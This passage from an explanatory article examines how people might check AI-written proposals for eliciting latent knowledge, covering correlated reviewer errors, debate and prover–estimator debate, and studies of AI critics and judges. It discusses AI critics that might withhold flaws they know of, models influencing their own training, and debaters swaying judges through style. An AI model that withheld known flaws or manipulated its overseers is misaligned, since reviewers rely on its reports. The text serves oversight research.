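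Now suppose all ten papers assume that future predictors will resemble present language models, and that if *P* is too narrow, there is a 10% chance that this assumption prevents any search from finding the predictors *P* leaves out. The reviewer should then think there is about a 9% chance that *P* is too narrow, which is more than 90 times higher than in the previous case. Another ten papers with the same assumption would leave the figure at 9%, but one paper that dropped the assumption could change it far more.

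Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of such correlations:

- **The AI systems.** Copies of one model share their weights, training data and training process, so they tend to share mistakes.
- **The reviewers.** People in the same field often have the same biases.
- **The research itself.** Papers borrow each other's assumptions, methods and concepts.

Some correlations between papers are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others don't show up when a reviewer compares papers two at a time. For example, when someone tosses two fair coins, how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent of each other, but any two together determine the third. Groups of papers can depend on each other in a similar way.

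Correlations can also appear suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't influence its own training. If a later model learns to, all their conclusions become doubtful at once.

Reviewers could avoid much of this by relying on a few decisive papers instead of hundreds of weak ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that if an AI system chooses the papers, reviewers have to trust its judgment about which ones matter. A worst-case solution to ELK has an advantage here because a single proof could replace many experiments. But the case for a broad *P* would probably still combine many pieces of evidence, which are likely to share assumptions.

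### How many wrong proposals get through

Most of the proposals a good reviewer accepts can be flawed if sound ones are rare. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 proposals for solving ELK, 10 are sound, and a reviewer accepts all 10 and rejects 95% of the 990 flawed ones. The reviewer still accepts about 50 flawed proposals, so only about 17% of the accepted proposals are sound.

A second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would catch 95% of the 50 flawed proposals that the first reviewer accepted, leaving two or three. About 80% of the accepted proposals would then be sound. A second reviewer with exactly the same blind spots would accept all 50.

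Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 1% of the flawed proposals, or about 10, contain a mistake that nobody in the field would recognize. Each additional reviewer removes some of the other flawed proposals but none of these, so at most half of the accepted proposals will be sound no matter how many reviewers there are.

Training on approval would let more flawed proposals through. If it lowered the first reviewer's success rate from 95% to 80%, about 198 would get through.

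| Who reviews the 1,000 proposals | Sound proposals accepted | Flawed proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 95% of flawed proposals | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| Two such reviewers with independent mistakes | 10 | 2 or 3 | 80% |
| Two such reviewers with the same blind spots | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| Any number of reviewers, if 1% of flawed proposals fool everyone | 10 | at least 10 | at most 50% |
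| One reviewer who catches 80% of flawed proposals | 10 | about 198 | 5% |

These figures also depend heavily on what share of proposals are sound. ARC's contest received 197 proposals and apparently no complete solution, so assuming that 1% are sound could be too optimistic. If only one proposal in 1,000 were sound, 29% of those approved by two independent reviewers would be sound.

Leike argued that wrongly rejecting good proposals matters less than accepting bad ones, because developers can always generate more. Generating more does increase the number of sound proposals accepted, but it doesn't make each accepted proposal more likely to be sound. If two independent reviewers each rejected half of the sound proposals, two or three sound proposals would survive along with two or three flawed ones. Generating ten times as many proposals would produce ten times as many of both, and each accepted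 proposal would still have only about a 50% chance of being sound.

Nobody has measured the 95% figure for conceptual work on alignment. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could help, in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This would show which kinds of error reviewers tend to miss. But it would cover only errors that the first team or its AI system had thought of, so it would probably leave out mistakes that nobody in the field would recognize.

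## Using AI systems to help check the research

Reviewers can ask another AI system to look for mistakes in an AI-written proposal, and it can read hundreds of proposals in the time a person needs for one. But when reviewers ask the system whether it knows of a flaw in an argument, they are asking for latent knowledge. The system may know of a flaw that they don't, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it will report what it knows.

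The SmartVault's problem can therefore recur with AI critics. Suppose developers train a critic on proposals that specialists have already judged. Training could produce a critic that reports every flaw it detects, or a counterpart of the human simulator, which reports only the flaws specialists would have noticed. Developers couldn't use the specialists' verdicts to tell the two apart.

### How serious is the circularity?

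AI help is only partly circular, because an AI critic can be useful before anyone has solved ELK. When it finds a flaw, it can specify a predictor, a bad reporter and a reason why training would produce that reporter, and people can check this description without trusting the critic. They have to rely on the critic's honesty and skill only when it reports no flaws.

ARC's argument against relying on AI assistants might seem to rule out even this. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that two methods of getting help from AI work perfectly. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other in front of a person, while *amplification* breaks a hard question into smaller ones that people and AI systems can answer. Under this assumption, the assistants would do science quickly and explain their results honestly.

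Christiano and colleagues concluded that this still wouldn't solve ELK. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors, while the assistants learn by forming hypotheses and testing them, so they may need different amounts of computation to reach the same knowledge. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computation than training one only to predict the shape. The predictor might likewise have learned a way to corrupt the camera that no assistant could discover and explain with a practical amount of computation.

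This argument applies less to a written proposal. Each step of a proposal has to be stated in terms that people can read, whereas nobody had to put the predictor's knowledge of the vault into words. If one step doesn't follow from the last, a critic can usually point that out in the same terms. Efficiency also matters less, because ARC wanted a reporter that adds little to the resources every model needs, whereas people need to review a general training strategy only once and could put a lot of effort into it.

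ARC also saw some hope in the difference between finding an answer and recognizing it. Christiano and colleagues imagined that aliens hand us the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch it run might work out in a few years which parts correspond to familiar objects. The right match might "click into place". This didn't satisfy them, because they wanted to describe how people would know a match was right.

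ARC's argument applies most directly to the claim that *P* is broad enough, which is partly a claim about which predictors training will produce. An AI system that had learned from the results of millions of training runs might predict this accurately without being able to give a reason that people understand. If it reported that *P* might not be broad enough, reviewers could not check its reasons and would have to decide whether to trust it.

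### Judging the work and judging how it was produced

How far people can trust the system's word depends on what they know about the system. Carlsmith calls an evaluation *output-focused* if it examines the work itself and *process-focused* if it examines how the work was produced. For example, to judge a string theory textbook, you can try to follow the physics, or you can look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

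Most judgments combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers who know less about an AI system than about a colleague may need to examine its paper more closely than they would the colleague's.

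Process-focused evaluation can also make it informative when a critic finds no flaws. If a critic has found 95% of the known flaws of some kind, its failure to find another is good evidence that there isn't one, provided it does as well on flaws nobody knows about. Carlsmith suggests studying how far such skills extend. For example, if people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about how it would do on level 3.

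Carlsmith is less sure how far output-focused methods can go, even with AI help. He doubts that a huge team of average online workers could judge new string theory research, even if someone split the work into small tasks and AI systems debated the important points. But he points out that the first AI researchers only need to be about as good as top human experts, so the gap between these AI researchers and their reviewers should be much smaller.

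He proposes to automate empirical alignment research first, because people can check it relatively well, and then use it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. The automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments like these:

- Keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with its help.
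- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help these people notice.
- Simulate a simple society, ask people and AI systems to forecast its future, and run the simulation to see who was right.

This plan suits AI agents because they are already good at improving a score, which here would be how often people reach the right verdict. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to design for fields like philosophy, where people agree on fewer answers. He also thinks building a system that can do conceptual research may not take much new conceptual research, just as one could build an AI physicist without doing much physics.

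In a later essay, Carlsmith says that philosophy may be especially hard to hand over to AI systems, because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a human concept to unfamiliar cases, even though people care how it is done. He suggests leaving the most delicate questions until safe AI systems can help with them. More controversially, he expects that much conceptual research, including constructing safety arguments for new AI systems, won't require such delicate judgments.

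ELK seems to involve both kinds of work. Looking for counterexamples where the reporter's answer is clearly wrong requires little agreement about philosophy. But deciding whether a predictor "knows" the diamond is gone, when it has no concept of a diamond, is much more like extending a human concept to a strange case.

### Debating one disputed step

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems defend opposite answers, and a person decides which one wins. Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, which means helping people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Debate partly avoids the circularity because developers reward the second system for exposing flaws instead of relying on it to volunteer them.

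The revised version of the fictional ELK paper covers only predictors that compute what happens before they compute what people will believe. Suppose system A defends this restriction and system B attacks it.

1. **Claim.** A says that every predictor must work in this order, because what people believe depends on what happens.
2. **Objection.** B describes a robber who rigs the camera so that the part of the picture with the pedestal always shows a diamond. The predictor can then work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the robber takes it.
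3. **Narrower claim.** A replies that this predictor would never need to work out whether the theft happens. It therefore wouldn't know about the theft, and nobody could blame the reporter for not mentioning it.
4. **Narrower objection.** B answers that the theft slightly changes a reflection on the wall. No person would notice, but the predictor has to forecast the whole picture, so it must work out whether the theft happens.
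5. **Verdict.** A person now has to decide only whether, once the camera is rigged, people's belief about the diamond depends on whether it is really there. It doesn't, so B wins.

The judge didn't have to think of the reflection or read the rest of the paper. But the verdict shows only that a predictor could work in the other order. If A now argues that training would never produce such a predictor, the debate is then about what training produces, which the judge may not be able to settle by thinking through one example.

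### Flaws that neither side can locate

B won because it could point to the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which both debaters know an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

Suppose debater A claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but B doesn't know which. B challenges a range, A divides it again, and B will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim, so the judge sees A win.

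Such *obfuscated arguments* also appeared in early debate experiments. An ELK paper could easily contain one. For example, it might divide all training methods into a hundred families and argue, family by family, that none produces a predictor outside *P*. A critic could have good reason to think there is an exception without being able to say where.

In *prover–estimator debate*, B no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, says how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims until a person can judge one directly. Alice gains points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more if the error is large.

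Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will usually pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low and she gains little. If she again hides the flaw among ten subclaims in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. She can no longer win just by making the flaw hard to find.

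Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice can win against any estimator if she is honest and has a suitable argument. They also prove that if she is dishonest, some estimator can keep her average winnings low without using much more computing power than she does. So under the theorem's conditions, training that reaches an equilibrium of this game produces a prover that is nearly always right.

Several of those conditions matter for ELK:

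- **Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument.** A hunch about which predictors training will produce isn't enough if she can't support it with subclaims that she can answer.
- **The argument must be stable.** Small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion.
- **Each claim must have only a few subclaims.** Going from five to ten raises the proven limit on Bob's work about 65,000-fold.
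- **The final human judgments must be right.** The theorem treats them as the truth.

Stability is the hardest condition to meet. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies won't change the majority. But suppose an argument requires twenty families of training methods to all be free of exceptions. If each has a 5% chance of containing one, and no two can both contain one, the chances add up to 100% and the conclusion is certain to be false. The claim that *P* leaves nothing out is fragile in the same way. One can set the protocol to tolerate such arguments, but it then no longer saves work compared with checking the whole argument.

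The guarantee against a dishonest prover is also an average over many questions, so it limits how often Alice can get away with a false claim, but she might still win on a particular one. This matters to people deciding whether to rely on a proposed ELK solution, because their decision depends on a single question.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error. So even a theorem about checking arguments can contain a mistake that its first readers miss.

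### Do AI critics and debates help in practice?

AI critics already find many real mistakes in research. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of the 316 problems an AI checker flagged in 60 published AI papers, more than four per paper. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports feedback from researchers who used an AI reviewer. The reviewer flagged one group's proof as invalid and found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months" in another group's work. It also sometimes rejected sound arguments because it misread them.

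It is harder to tell how much the critics miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory proof that Claude and GPT models checked for twelve rounds without finding an error. A checker that Liu had helped to develop then found one, although it used an older GPT model. In this checker, one AI agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. The same approach found mistakes in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI, whose own model had overlooked them. The review procedure can therefore matter as much as the model, and even twelve clean reports may be weak evidence if they all come from similar reviews.

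Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how often AI models miss flaws in *Tampered ML*. They took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and planted a flaw in a copy of each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. AI models then had to choose the sounder design in each pair. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both presentation orders for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A human check suggested that about 14% of the pairs were faulty, so the scores may somewhat understate the models' ability.

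When the models made mistakes, they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked specific, transparent or conventional. One model favored a design that leaked information to the method being tested, because the leak was at least disclosed. The same tendency could lead models to overrate an ELK paper that states a bad assumption clearly and follows common practice.

Human reviewers may also accept criticism they can't judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature journals. One scientist marked several criticisms as correct, but admitted to not being an expert in the procedure and found them only "reasonable". A critic that invents problems could mislead this scientist as easily as an author who hides real ones could.

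Debate should help here, because someone answers the critic. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read AI-written arguments and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

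| What the participants had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with several people's votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading a debate helped people judge which statement was true, while hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the false statement half the time, did not. But people who read a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time. Discussing the debate in a group was no more accurate than counting votes. People who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, so reviewers could take low confidence as a reason to check again.

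Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of one small open model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge thousands of debates about ELK proposals without human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

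People's verdicts also depend on how the debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Changing one side's style of argument moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only changes that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in an ordinary debate may be smaller. But developers who train debaters to win would also select for styles that sway judges.

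These experiments used factual questions and puzzles with known answers. They are reasonable evidence that an opponent can help people notice mistakes, but weaker evidence about conceptual questions, where specialists may disagree.

### Splitting the question into smaller ones

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can safely accept an AI system's claim after a series of small checks. In their example, an organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates one, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing the conflict, whatever the AI system says. With enough of these checks, the organizer is unlikely to accept a bad schedule.

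More checks also give the organizer more chances to make a mistake. Someone who checks 100 entries and wrongly faults 1% of correct ones will approve a correct schedule only 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore require limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out a check wrongly.

People could probably estimate both rates for the steps of a proof. But no one has a list of all possible predictors to sample at random from, so no one can say how likely a given check is to reveal that *P* has left one out.

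Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to splitting up judgments about alignment. The first is that some of the smaller questions are still difficult to judge. A reviewer might have to decide how well the results of an experiment on a deliberately trained model apply to the next real model, and experts may disagree. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

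Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment that shows how splitting an argument among judges can go wrong. Each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The second objection concerns how to combine the answers. This is easy in a deductive argument, because the conclusion is true if the premises are. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and several may depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't handle these dependencies well enough. Prover–estimator debate partly addresses this, since Bob can specify how a few subclaims depend on one another, but his work grows too fast for him to do this with a large body of research.

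### Training on easier questions

Developers could instead train AI systems on research questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Developers then ask it to design a new test that shows whether a model is honest. The two tasks seem related, since both require understanding how models behave.

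But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system will learn to predict flawed results. Developers also can't measure whether the skill has carried over, because they would have to score the new test, and they trained the system because they couldn't do that reliably. Carlsmith's physics problems provide some evidence, but success at level 2 doesn't rule out a change at level 3.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could develop a theory that predicts how training carries over to new tasks, or they could get better at judging the hard tasks directly, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

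### Tests with answers that someone knows

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing which methods work by using hard judgments whose answers somebody knows. One option is to give non-experts various kinds of AI assistance on questions that only experts can judge, then compare the non-experts' verdicts with the experts'. Researchers could choose questions with many connected pieces of evidence, to see whether a method handles those too.

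Researchers could also test an AI system on research projects that finished after its training data ends. They could give the system the notes, code and meeting records from halfway through a project and see whether it continues the work as well as people did. They could also ask teams of non-experts and AI systems to reproduce the results, and vary how the teams divide and review the work.

*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes a small test in which its author asked three AI models to check the key results of published papers. Each paper contained a mistake that the author had helped to correct or point out, and the author planned to challenge the models' answers where necessary. Someone who already knows where the mistake is can recognize a right answer more easily, but may also steer a model towards it. A reviewer checking a new ELK proposal couldn't steer a model this way,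 because they wouldn't know where any mistakes were.

ARC's contest could provide material for a similar test. Non-specialists could judge some of the 197 proposals with help from AI critics, and researchers could compare the results with ARC's verdicts. But the AI systems were probably trained on ARC's published counterexamples, so new proposals with unpublished counterexamples would make a fairer test. The experts' verdicts might also be wrong, since one ARC judge confused two entries.

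A method might do well on these tests because of what human experts have already written. When experts understand a question, AI systems have usually learned from their papers and can explain the experts' reasons to a beginner. No expert has yet written down why a particular *P* covers every predictor that training could produce, so an AI system that helps people judge that claim would have to come up with its own reasons.
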